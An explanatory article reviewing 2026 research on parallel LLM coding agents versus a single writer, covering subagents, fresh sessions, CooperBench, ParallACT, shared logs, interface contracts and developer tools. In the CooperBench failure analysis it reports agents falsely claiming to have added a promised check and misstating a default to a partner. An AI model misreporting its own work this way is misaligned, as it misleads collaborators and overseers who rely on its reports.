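With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence recovered most of the average gain from subagents. It raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. But a few tasks account for much of this success. On atlas, a database schema tool, the score rose from 47% to 75% with the sentence and to 77% with subagents. Across all tasks, the median gain was only 1.3 points with the sentence and 4.9 with subagents.

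The sentence also worked only in some settings. It didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol in dsh, another coding tool, on four of the same tasks. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which had no original program to run, the agent's scores fell when the researchers told it to check every example in the specification. GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may already have been checking enough.

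#### A fresh start on the same code

Lyu and colleagues ran much longer tests to see what happened when agents couldn't stop early. They used three hard programs: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language. Single agents could work for up to 20 hours. Multi-agent runs usually had a four-hour limit and an instruction to use up to 20 subagents aggressively, giving each a separate module.

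A single agent's progress had usually slowed after 8 to 12 hours. The researchers then continued from its code in two separate sessions, one that resumed the same conversation and one that started with an empty conversation and cleared it every three hours. They compared the two on three programs with two models each. The sessions that started empty were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly higher in only one, GPT-6.1 Sol on the program delta.

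In that case, the resumed session had one unfinished item in its notes, syntax highlighting. It used 52 of its next 55 comparisons with the original program on this item and passed no additional tests in the first hour. Two fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a much wider range of features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests in the same time.

The agent had narrowed its focus before the session next compacted its context, so bad summaries don't seem to have caused the problem. In the GPT-5.6 Sol session that compacted 15 times, every summary recorded exactly which test case the agent was working on. An accurate summary of an agent's current goal can therefore keep the agent working on that goal after it has stopped being useful.

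Restarting an agent still leaves only one session editing the code at a time, and each session can read everything that earlier sessions wrote. However, the new session has no access to reasons that its predecessor never recorded. The study measured test scores and didn't report whether fresh sessions reversed earlier design choices.

#### More modular code

Multi-agent runs produced more modular code, which is the study's clearest finding in favour of parallel writers. On delta, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the multi-agent setup produced 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. The original program has 76 files. Across the three long tasks, functions in the multi-agent code were shorter and had fewer branches.

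The difference depends on the model and on how the agents share the work. In shorter runs, where GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents wrote almost nothing, the single-agent and multi-agent setups both typically produced one file. In the long runs, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent produced a median of 21 files, close to the multi-agent setup's 26.

When both GPT-5.6 Sol setups had spent $260 on delta, the multi-agent setup passed 84.0% of tests and the single agent 75.2%. Fresh sessions didn't close this gap, so Lyu and colleagues suggest that modular code also contributed to it. They also gave a single agent the multi-agent setup's instructions, including the advice to split the work into modules, but no subagents. It recovered at most a quarter of the lead the multi-agent setup had after four hours.

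This evidence is limited. The delta comparison at equal cost used one run of each setup, and the researchers chose delta for the long tests because it had shown the largest gain from subagents. On lightningcss, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent also put everything in one file, yet the two setups ended within a point of each other.

### Breaks in code that has to fit together

The Lua interpreter with the missing call stack shows both the benefit and the risk of dividing code among writers. The subagents' libraries passed a few tests that the single agent's version failed. Overall, however, the multi-agent version scored 90.1% after two hours, while the single agent's version scored 94.5% after four. Lyu and colleagues ran each setup only once on this task.

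They also recorded an ordinary interface conflict in a GPT-6.1 Sol run on solar. One subagent called another's module with an argument that the module didn't accept. This made 34 tests fail until a third subagent fixed the module 80 minutes later.

A single writer can make similar mistakes. In a "coupling break", an agent edits code that every input passes through, and the change rejects valid input for another feature. Coupling breaks made up 15 of the 27 breaks the researchers could explain in single-agent runs and 15 of the 22 in multi-agent runs. Only six of the multi-agent cases involved editing or calling a subagent's code.

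The lead agent on solar added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line in a Solidity program has. The agent then ran 27 checks, but it missed the error because they all used one-line programs. Having the whole history in one context wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the agent had access to the relevant code but didn't test the right input.

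Multi-agent runs lost more working features than single-agent runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they permanently lost about 14.4 passing tests per hour, compared with 1.4 for single agents. Multi-agent runs also did several times as much work per hour, which may explain part of the difference.

Two of the 30 long multi-agent runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs. The difference is suggestive, but two failures spread at random across all 68 runs would both fall in the multi-agent group about 19% of the time. In one of the two failed runs, on delta, the lead agent merged a subagent's work into a 7,455-line file and left unresolved conflict markers in the code.

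### What a single writer costs

A single writer may not take much longer than parallel subagents on ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, the average run took about 40 minutes with or without subagents. Using subagents saved about seven minutes on NL2Repo and eight with GPT-6.1 Sol, but added six minutes with GPT-6 Sol.

The wait can be much longer on large programs. In the long tests with GPT-6.1 Sol, single agents took 20 to 47 hours to spend as much as the multi-agent setup spent in four. After four hours on solar, the multi-agent setup had passed 85.4% of the tests and the single agent 73.0%. Once the single agent had spent as much as the multi-agent setup, it was 6.7 points ahead. A developer might reasonably choose subagents for such a task if meeting a deadline matters more than staying within a fixed budget.

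Long contexts also slow the agent down. To avoid reprocessing the whole context for each new token, a model stores intermediate results in a KV-cache. *CliffCompaction* (2026) identifies this cache as the main memory and computing bottleneck in long sessions. Compaction shrinks the cache but can lose decisions. Splitting the work among shorter contexts didn't save money in Lyu and colleagues' tests, because the additional agents used more tokens than the shorter contexts saved.

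The lack of fresh starts is easier to fix. A developer can restart the writer when its progress slows, or bring in a reviewer that hasn't seen the history. On delta with GPT-6.1 Sol, the two series of fresh sessions reached 91.7% and 89.3%, about the same as the multi-agent setup's 90.1% at the same cost. The agent that kept its original conversation reached only 82.5%.

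## Letting parallel agents see and discuss each other's work

Subagents could keep writing in parallel if each could find out in time what the others had chosen. Yan advised developers to share full traces, but how much a trace helps depends on whose it is and when it arrives. A lead agent could arrange the sharing in four ways:

- give every subagent a copy of its own trace at the start
- run the subagents one after another, each with the traces of all the earlier ones
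- let subagents that run at the same time read each other's traces as they grow
- keep the traces private, but let subagents exchange messages or write in a common log of decisions

### When a choice becomes visible

Suppose the lead agent in the python-fsutil run had divided the work at minute 10, one subagent had decided at minute 12 that the permissions function would return an integer, and the other had decided at minute 14 that the tests would expect a string.

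As in the Flappy Bird example, a copy of the lead agent's trace would end at the split, here minute 10, so it would contain neither choice. It would only stop the subagents from contradicting anything settled before then, such as a request from the user for strings.

More generally, let a be the time of the first choice, b the time of the second, and d the delay before the first choice reaches the second agent's context. The second agent can take the first choice into account only if

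b ≥ a + d

When each subagent gets a copy of the trace at the split, it learns of the others' later choices only after it has finished, if at all. The condition therefore fails for every pair of choices that parallel subagents make after the split.

If the subagents run in sequence, the condition always holds, because the subagent writing the tests starts after the function is finished. That subagent may still overlook the return type or decide to change it. The first subagent also can't allow for what later ones will need, so a later subagent may have to rewrite the earlier code. Running in sequence gives up the time that running in parallel could save.

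Live access to traces makes d short but not zero, because the first agent has to finish the step that contains the choice and the second has to reach a point where it reads new material. The test author learns about the integer in time if this takes 90 seconds, but may not if the function's author writes a whole file in one three-minute step.

When two agents make conflicting choices within d of each other, each learns of the conflict only after making its own choice. Both might then switch to the other's choice, so that the function now returns a string and the tests expect an integer. To avoid this, they need a rule for whose choice stands. The rule could keep the earlier choice, which requires a single record of the order of choices, or it could always let the function's author decide its return type.

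Messages and logs involve the same delay, and they contain only what the agents writing them chose to include. A full trace includes the line of code that returns an integer, even if the agent that wrote it never treated this as a decision. But the reader has to notice that line among tens of thousands of tokens.

### What it costs to read every trace

Suppose five subagents each have a 40,000-token trace, and each reads the other four. Each subagent reads 4 × 40,000 = 160,000 extra tokens, or 800,000 across all five, not counting later updates to the traces. Including its own trace, each would have 200,000 tokens in its context, the limit in Anthropic's 2025 research system.

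For n subagents with traces of length L, sharing adds n(n − 1)L tokens in total, which grows roughly with the square of the number of subagents. Twenty subagents, as in the seqtk run, would each read 760,000 extra tokens, for a total of 15.2 million. Running five subagents in sequence adds 400,000 tokens, half as many as live sharing, because the first reads no earlier traces, the second reads one, and so on.

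The extra text also adds to the cost of every later step, because the model processes its whole context each time. Providers charge less for cached text. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) counts a cached token as a tenth of a fresh one, which is close to the rate for Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, 160,000 extra tokens add the equivalent of 16,000 fresh tokens to each of a subagent's steps, or 800,000 over 50 more steps.

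### CooperBench: two agents who can talk

Messages use far fewer tokens than traces, and CooperBench (Khatua et al., January 2026) tests whether they are enough for agents to coordinate. Its 652 tasks use 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents add different features to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Every pair of features has a joint solution, but in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict.

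Each agent works in its own container, sees only the description of its own feature, and can take up to 100 actions. It can message the other agent at any time, and the text appears in that agent's next prompt. The agents are told that their two branches will be merged and asked to tell each other exactly which lines they will edit. A pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features.

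The table shows how many of the 652 tasks each model solved, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |
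| All five | 1,039 (32%) | 558 (17%) | 46% |

On a subset of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

#### The 30% and 50% figures

Khatua and colleagues write that agents are on average 30% less successful together than alone, but that the gap is around 50% for the leading models. The 50% figure is a rounded relative loss. GPT-5, Claude and MiniMax solved a combined total of 858 tasks when working alone and 442 when working in pairs, which is 48% fewer.

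The 30% average doesn't follow from the published counts, which are the better guide. Across all five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents, a drop of about 15 percentage points. A separate calculation that weights all levels of difficulty equally gives a relative drop of 41%. Khatua and colleagues call the 30% an average drop in success in the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but this doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

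#### Fewer merge conflicts, but no more successes

The researchers also ran the pairs without messages. Messages helped with merging. With only an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But CooperBench also tries two more forgiving ways to merge, and with these, most of the tasks that messages had helped with succeeded without messages too. GPT-5 pairs then succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. The average success rate across the five models was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

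The agents mainly used messages to settle who would edit which lines. Pairs that began with a plan had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. The benefit of early planning appeared in seven of eight difficulty bands, so easier tasks don't seem to explain it.

The two agents that agreed on which lines to edit but never discussed values were working on Jinja, a Python template library. Both were extending a function that groups items by a shared property. One agent had to add an option for case-sensitive grouping, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about where each would edit. The first agent correctly left case sensitivity off by default. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options,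 but it reported in a message that case sensitivity was on by default, and neither agent corrected the error.

#### Why talking didn't help

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a cause:

- In 42%, an agent had a wrong belief about its partner. The partner had clearly said what it was doing, but the agent carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code had no such check.
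- In 26%, communication itself failed. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 runs, but different failures seem to need different remedies. Access to the partner's files would have exposed the missing check. It might not have helped in the largest group, because the agent already had the relevant information and didn't act on it. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training partly explains this, since it teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify, and an agent couldn't verify anything on its partner's branch. They suggest that an agent send its partner the exact signature of the function it has written, so that the partner has something definite to build on.

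A few pairs did coordinate well. Typically, one agent proposed a precise division of the work and the other explicitly confirmed it.

### Results with 2026 models

The models tested on CooperBench all date from 2025. Mediratta and colleagues tested newer models on ParallACT, a similar benchmark with 155 pairs of tasks. Its success rates aren't directly comparable with CooperBench's, because it uses different tasks, which the researchers selected to require coordination. The tasks in each pair come from two separate developers, so most conditions have no lead agent.

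In the 85 "contradictory" pairs, both tasks change the same code, and simply merging two correct solutions fails, though a single solution to both tasks exists. In one pair, one agent had to tighten a function's rules for valid names, and another had to add an option that accepts names with dots. The first rewrote the body of the function without the option, and the second added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no merge of the two passed both sets of tests. In the 70 "complementary" pairs, the two parts need a common interface. For example, one part identifies a type of network switch, and the other uses that identification to name its software.

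The table gives the percentage of pairs solved, first for contradictory and then for complementary tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs. The last column averages six combinations of a coding tool and an open-weight model, which attempted all the pairs.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8 | Open-weight models |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent does both tasks | 62 / 86 | 60 / 72 |
| One agent delegates each task to a subagent | 58 / 77 | 46 / 59 |
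| Two agents take turns, once each | 54 / 77 | 60 / 71 |
| Parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16 / 57 | 19 / 53 |
| Parallel agents, aware but without messages | 26 / 60 | 19 / 58 |
| Parallel agents with free messages | 20 / 63 | 24 / 66 |
| Parallel agents with planned checkpoints | 22 / 71 | 27 / 64 |
| Parallel agents with messages and each other's task | 56 / 83 | 48 / 71 |

The gap between one agent and two parallel agents was therefore still large in 2026, especially when both had to change the same code. Messages helped slightly more than in CooperBench. For the open-weight models, both kinds of messaging were significantly better than awareness alone. Opus 4.8 did best with planned checkpoints and a separate inbox for each agent, solving 32% of contradictory pairs and 77% of complementary ones. On contradictory pairs, the improvement over unaware agents was barely significant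 (p = 0.04), and this setup used more than twice as many tokens as a single agent.

The setup in the second row is the closest to a lead agent with subagents. An Opus 4.8 agent that knew both tasks and delegated them did almost as well on contradictory pairs as one that wrote everything itself, while the open-weight models' performance dropped more when they delegated. Mediratta and colleagues describe telling the agent to delegate, but not telling it to run the subagents at the same time, so this row isn't a clean test of parallel work.

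#### Agents wrote early and read late

The Opus 4.8 agents usually discussed the code that both of them needed. On contradictory pairs, 88% of conversations covered this code and 59% reached a definite agreement. On complementary pairs, 76% covered it and 74% reached a definite agreement.

But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% of the messages before making their first edit. Agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. In the timing condition above, d was long because recipients didn't check, even though the channel was fast. Late reading can't fully explain the CooperBench results, however, because messages there appeared automatically in the next prompt.

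Telling each agent its partner's task raised success much more than a channel alone. With that information, agents named one of themselves as owner of the disputed code in 85% of conversations on contradictory pairs, and merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Some of that difference may come from easier tasks, but it fits the idea that agents need a rule on whose choice stands. In 15% of conversations, one agent took on both tasks and the other withdrew, which amounts to having a single writer.

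#### Taking turns

Having two agents take turns recovered most of the performance that parallel agents lost. With Opus 4.8, success on contradictory pairs rose from 16% to 54%, and token use hardly changed. The second agent started from the first one's finished code, so it could build on that agent's choices instead of guessing them.

Giving each agent a second turn used far more tokens and did not reliably improve results. The order in which agents went also mattered for the open-weight models, which solved 60% of contradictory pairs in one order and 46% in the other. A lead agent that runs its subagents in sequence may therefore have to consider which one goes first, and with 20 subagents it would have to wait for all 20 to run one after another.

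### Messages that arrive during the work

If agents read messages too late, the harness could deliver them while the agents work. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a team of four Claude Code agents that answer difficult questions about existing software. In both versions, the agents explore the code, divide the question, work on their parts, review each other's findings and submit an answer. In one version, an agent has to stop working to listen for messages, so the agents share nothing until the review. In the other, a background process waits for messages and shows them to the agent between steps.

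With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of questions answered completely rose from 51.6% to 62.1%. Across the 124 questions, the team gained 15 complete answers and lost two. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by about as much.

For example, the full answer to a question about MinIO, a storage server, required a record of individual requests, which the server doesn't print by default. In the version without live messages, one agent found the setting that turns on the record but never mentioned it, and the team then unanimously approved a wrong statement. In the live version, an agent turned on the setting and sent the records to the others. The team met all 16 grading criteria in the live version, compared with 11 in the other.

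The live version also told agents to report discoveries at once, so some of the gain may come from the instructions rather than faster delivery. The agents weren't allowed to change the source code, so the result supports live messages for parallel reading but doesn't test them for parallel writing. The live version met 47 grading criteria that the other version missed, but it missed 23 that the other met, possibly because messages distracted the agents.

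Ren and colleagues, who built the tool, report that the live team cost $19.45 per question and a single agent cost $2.96. Six independent runs of a single agent cost nearly as much as the team, but the best of those runs answered only 37.9% of the questions.

### A common log

Agents can share work through a log that any agent can consult later, rather than through messages sent to particular agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeLM, a system with no lead agent. Its agents write short entries in a log they can add to but not edit. An entry can record a fact with its evidence, an approach that failed, or a finished piece of work, and the agent writing it can attach files. Each agent sees only the entries added since it last read the log.

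A separate queue lists the work. The first agent to claim an item gets it, and no agent can hold two unfinished items. In one run, two agents had begun to adjust the same measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's claim, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

This rule determines which agent does a piece of work, but not the choices the agent makes while doing it. Two agents working on different items can still pick incompatible data formats, and the log helps only if one of them records its format before the other commits to its own.

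Reading the log takes far fewer tokens than reading full traces. On average, the log held fewer than 15,000 tokens at the end of a task, even with four agents, whereas three siblings' traces of 40,000 tokens each would total 120,000. Reading the log accounted for 1.7% to 3.7% of total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.7% to 17.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

Two Opus 5.5 agents with the log averaged 93.3% on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line benchmark. A single Claude Code agent averaged 81.7%, and Claude Code with its own subagents averaged 80.0%. The pair also took half as long as the single agent and cost slightly less.

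Mao and colleagues then replaced the log with direct messages. Two agents were now barely faster than one, and with GPT-6 Astra the average score fell by 3 points. The drop in accuracy is much less certain than the loss of speed, because there were only ten tasks and the full system's scores had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs.

DeLM also avoids some of the difficulty that parallel subagents face, because every agent submits its own complete solution. An agent can import another agent's files, test them with its own and change whatever doesn't fit, so nobody has to merge two halves written by agents that never saw them together. However, four agents were less accurate than two in three of four comparisons on long tasks, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the risks of building more of each solution from other agents' work.

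### Full traces against briefs

None of these experiments compared subagents given full traces with subagents given only briefs, so none directly tests Yan's advice. Yan doesn't report such a comparison either.

The nearest test is in ParallACT. When two agents took turns, the second saw either the current files alone or the files and the history of the first agent's edits. Seeing the history did not clearly help. Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory pairs was 54% without the history and 50% with it, and its rate on complementary pairs was 77% either way. The open-weight models' success rate on contradictory pairs fell from 60% to 53% with the history.

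The history also made agents more likely to undo each other's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. The history doubled overwrites, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. In the transcripts, agents often seemed to mistake the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it. The first agent's task passed its tests in 37% of the runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of the runs without one.

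A full trace might not have this effect, because it would include the first agent's instructions and the second agent could see that the edits served another purpose. Still, the experiment shows that more information about another agent's work can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. Yan's own advice had also become less absolute by 2026. Yan then recommended sharing as much context as possible, including to-do lists and plan files, and said that doing so without overwhelming the receiving agent was an open problem.

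### Cognition's manager and child agents

Cognition has put a version of this into its product. A manager Devin can split up a job too large for one agent, such as a change affecting a dozen services, and start child Devins to do the parts. It tracks their progress and combines the results. Yan wrote in April 2026 that making such a team coherent took more work than Cognition had expected.

One problem was that agents assumed they shared state with their children when they didn't. A manager might tell a child to use "the same error format as before", although the child has never seen that format. The child has to guess, and two children might guess differently. By contrast, the most common cause of failure in the 50 failed CooperBench runs was that an agent ignored what its partner had told it.

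Child agents also didn't pass on discoveries by default. If one finds that a service rejects dates in a certain format, it should tell the manager, which can then warn the siblings that use the same service. Managers gave overly detailed orders, which backfired when they didn't know the code well enough.

Yan says each of these problems took dedicated work and that Cognition was still improving on all of them. He gives no figures for how often the problems occurred or how much the fixes helped.

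He prefers this arrangement to networks of agents that negotiate with each other, which he calls "mostly a distraction". ParallACT partly supports this view, because parallel agents did best when one of them took charge of the disputed code. But a manager also adds to the delay before siblings can see and use a discovery, because each one has to pass through the manager first.

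## Settling shared choices before the work is split

When a lead agent makes a choice before it starts its subagents, it can include that choice in their briefs so that they don't learn of it too late. If the briefs for python-fsutil's permissions function and its tests had both given the type as a string, each subagent would have had it in context from the first step.

The method has four steps:

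1. Find the choices that more than one part depends on.
2. Fix each of them in an interface contract, a written statement of how the parts connect, or in shared code that every subagent starts from.
3. Give each file one owner, the only agent allowed to edit it.
4. Start the subagents, and give each one the contract and a list of the files it owns.

### A list or a dictionary

The clash between a list and a dictionary in *The Specification Gap* is a small worked example. Two agents each write three of the six methods in a class called AssessmentSystem, which keeps students' grades. Agent A writes the methods that add a student, calculate a student's average and calculate a course average. Agent B writes the methods that record a score, list the students who failed a course and find the top student.

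In the experiment, agent A stored the scores in a list, and agent B stored them in a dictionary organized by student and course. Combining their methods produced a class that failed all 31 tests. When the combined class used A's constructor (the method that sets up an object's data), B's code tried to store a score in a list under a student's ID, which Python doesn't allow.

A lead agent could find the shared choices in advance by noting which stored data each method reads and writes. All six methods use the students' records or scores, so both agents' code must match how the class stores them. Agent B also keeps running totals while it looks for the top student, but no other method reads these, so B can store them in any format.

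Calls between methods create shared choices too. If B's top-student method called A's average method, both agents would need to know what the average method returns for a student with no scores. Agent A's method returned 0.0, although the full specification describes the result as a number or None, Python's marker for a missing value.

An instruction to use a dictionary would still leave too much open, because one agent could look up scores by student and another by student and course together. A more useful contract for this class might be:

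```python
self.students = {}
# student name -> {"name": ..., "grade": ..., "major": ...,
#                  "courses": {course name: score}}
# get_gpa(name) returns a float, or None if there are no scores
```

The first line is code that both agents can start from, but the comments work only if the agents read and follow them. In a language like Rust, the lead agent could define the whole record as a type, and the compiler would reject code that doesn't match it. The lead agent could also write a test that uses both agents' methods by adding a student, recording a score and getting the average.

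### One owner for each file

File ownership determines which agent can edit a file and whose choice stands if agents disagree. The lead agent could assign agent A a file for the code that stores grades and agent B a separate file for the code that produces reports. If B needed a new field in the student record, it would ask A to add it. Anthropic's four-part brief can include the contract under the output format and the list of files under the boundaries.

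Assigning owners to files might prevent more failures than writing contracts, since Li and colleagues recorded far more cases of agents writing to the same or related files than of missing contracts. But files with separate owners can still be incompatible, as the permissions function and its tests were. Shared components also need owners, or nobody may build them, as happened with the Lua interpreter's call stack.

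### Dividing the work so that fewer choices are shared

A lead agent can also divide the work so that fewer choices affect more than one part. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing the same program. Parnas found that with the conventional division, changing how the program stored its lines of text would require changing every module. The other division was clearly more flexible and easier to understand.

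David Parnas's advice, which Normand reads out in a podcast episode about the paper, was to start with a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change. Each module should then hide one of these decisions from the others. Parnas thought it was almost always a mistake to start from a flow chart of the program's steps.

In the grading example, agent A could write all the code that reads or writes the stored data, including a function that returns one student's scores. Agent B would write its reports using that function. A could then store the data in a list or a dictionary, or switch later, without affecting B. The agents would still have to agree on what the function returns.

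### The specification-gap experiment

In March 2026, Chacón Sartori tested how much a more detailed specification helps two agents write compatible code. He used 51 tasks from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and wrote four versions of each specification. The two most detailed versions name the data structures, with instructions such as "add to the job_listings list". In the third, an instruction might be only "Publish positions", and the fourth gives just the methods' names and arguments.

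In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class with the constructor visible. In the other, two agents wrote alternate methods without seeing the constructor, and a program combined their methods. Chacón Sartori told one of the two to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries. All agents in the main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.

The table shows the average percentage of tests passed.

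| What the specification contains | One agent | Two agents | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full descriptions and examples | 88.6 | 58.2 | 30.4 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8 | 43.0 | 34.8 |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| Names and arguments only | 55.8 | 24.6 | 31.3 |

A more detailed specification helped one agent about as much as two. Both conditions lost about 33 points between the most and least detailed versions, and the gap between their scores didn't vary significantly. If detail helped mainly by improving coordination, the gap should have narrowed as detail increased. The pair did lose a larger share of its score, 58% compared with 37% for the single agent.

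Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave similar results over three runs. The gap between its single agent and its pairs ranged from 25.5 points with the fullest specification to 38.8 without the examples, so the examples may have helped its pairs coordinate. Results on individual tasks varied much more than the averages. For example, with Sonnet 4 and the fullest specification, the pair beat the single agent on 13.7% of tasks.

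#### Coordination cost and missing information

The single agent had the advantages of making all the choices itself and being able to see the constructor. To separate these effects, Chacón Sartori ran both conditions with and without the constructor on 50 tasks. The table averages the results across all four levels of detail.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
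| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

When every agent could see the constructor, two agents scored 15.7 points lower than one, which is the loss from coordination. Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowered its score by 11.2 points, which is the loss from missing information. Together, these losses account for about 27 of the 31 points between the best and worst conditions. The other four arise because hiding the constructor lowered the pair's score more than the single agent's.

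The method described above most resembles the condition where both agents had the full specification and the same constructor. Even in that condition, the pair scored 70.8%, compared with 88.4% for the single agent.

Chacón Sartori argues that the preferences he planted didn't cause this remaining gap, but both agents still had those preferences in their instructions. One had to keep a constructor that might create a dictionary while following a general rule to use lists. To support his argument, he would need to test pairs without opposing preferences. He also set a higher sampling temperature for the pairs, which makes their choices more varied.

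The planted preferences probably make the gap larger than it would be between ordinary copies of one model, which often share defaults. Chacón Sartori argues that they represent a realistic risk because developers do give agents different standing instructions. He also assigned methods to the agents alternately to make them depend on each other as much as possible, which a lead agent following Parnas would try to avoid.

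#### A detector for conflicting code

Chacón Sartori also built a conflict detector that compares the structure of the two agents' code before it is merged. For example, it flags a field that one agent sets up as a list and the other as a dictionary. It doesn't use a language model, so it takes almost no compute to run.

When the specification contained only names and arguments, 96.7% of the tasks the detector flagged did fail, meaning the combined class passed fewer than half its tests. With the fullest specification, 43.5% of flagged tasks failed. Much of this difference comes from how often the pairs failed overall. With the barest specification, they failed 43 of 51 tasks, so a detector that flagged every task would have been right 84% of the time.

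The detector missed 37% of failures overall. For example, it can't detect conflicts where two agents both use dictionaries but expect different key names. It also raises false alarms when the agents' data structures differ in ways that don't affect the tests.

#### One agent merges two drafts

In a final experiment on 53 tasks, two agents with opposing preferences each wrote their part seeing only names and arguments. A third agent then combined their drafts into one class.

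| What the merging agent saw besides the drafts | Tests passed |
|---|---:|
| Names and arguments | 52.7% |
| Names and arguments, plus a conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, plus a conflict report | 82.3% |

Chacón Sartori concludes that the full specification is enough to repair the damage, and that teams should improve their specifications before building conflict detectors. His results support that advice for this kind of task, because a report that one agent used a list and the other a dictionary doesn't show which one the tests require.

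The agent behind the recovery to 88.9% had both parallel drafts and could rewrite anything. A single agent that wrote the class from the full specification without drafts scored 88.3%, so the drafts added almost nothing. The recovery therefore doesn't show that a full specification lets agents write compatible parts in parallel, and it supports using a single writer at least as strongly.

Without the full specification, the merging agent still passed 52.7% of tests, close to the 55.8% that a single agent scored from names and arguments in the main experiment. Having one agent make the final choices seems to have removed most of the coordination problem, while the specification supplied information missing from both drafts.

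### Choices that appear only during the work

A contract, like a brief, covers only the choices that the lead agent foresees. Suppose agent B discovers that two students can have the same name. The contract specifies that records are looked up by name, so adding the second student would overwrite the first student's record. The lead agent has to change the contract, and agent A has to learn of the change before it writes more code that relies on names. This brings back the delays that settling the choice in advance was meant to avoid.

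Writing a longer contract also takes time. Suppose a single agent would need time T for the whole job, the lead agent spends a fraction c of that time on the contract and shared code, and the rest divides evenly among n subagents. The total time is then

cT + (1 − c)T / n

If writing the contract takes 10% of the time one agent would need for the whole job, 20 subagents can still finish almost seven times as fast as that agent, but less than twice as fast if it takes 50%. A contract that settled everything would be close to the finished program, leaving little to divide. Parnas's approach shortens the contract by leaving out whatever each part can hide from the others.

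Cursor found that fixed plans also caused problems when it used large groups of agents to build a web browser. In one early version, a planning agent laid out the whole approach before other agents carried it out. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this version had trouble adjusting when new issues appeared. Some agents went in counterproductive directions and couldn't correct themselves until the next round of planning.

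### How developers separate parallel sessions

Developers who run several coding agents face the same problem, even when they assign the tasks themselves. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research, most of whom usually ran two to four sessions at once.

Eleven of the 14 developers divided their code or tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One looked for ideas that didn't involve the same file, and another chose three threads that didn't rely on each other. Some also gave each session its own branch or working copy. Two ran parallel sessions only on separate projects. The remaining developer accepted overlap and resolved merge conflicts later.

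The developers mostly avoided shared choices by picking independent work, though several also prepared specifications, plans and instruction files. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that reads a developer's task list and code and proposes which tasks can run together. It looks for tasks that edit the same file and tasks that need another task's result. In their example, two tasks change the file tickets.py, so the tool schedules them one after the other. Another task, testing how a program retries failed operations, has to wait until an agent has settled the retry limits.

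In a study of ParallelPilot, 16 developers each worked on one project with the tool and another without it, for up to 20 minutes per project. They completed an average of 5.69 of six tasks with it, compared with 4.19 without it. Their peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and they reported less overlap between agents. They didn't feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents.

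The tool also recorded each session and showed a live dashboard, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from better planning. Participants didn't have to review or merge code. The study therefore provides good evidence that the tool helped people finish short tasks, but much less evidence about whether the parts would have fitted together in a larger product.

### Anthropic's C compiler

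In a much larger test, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

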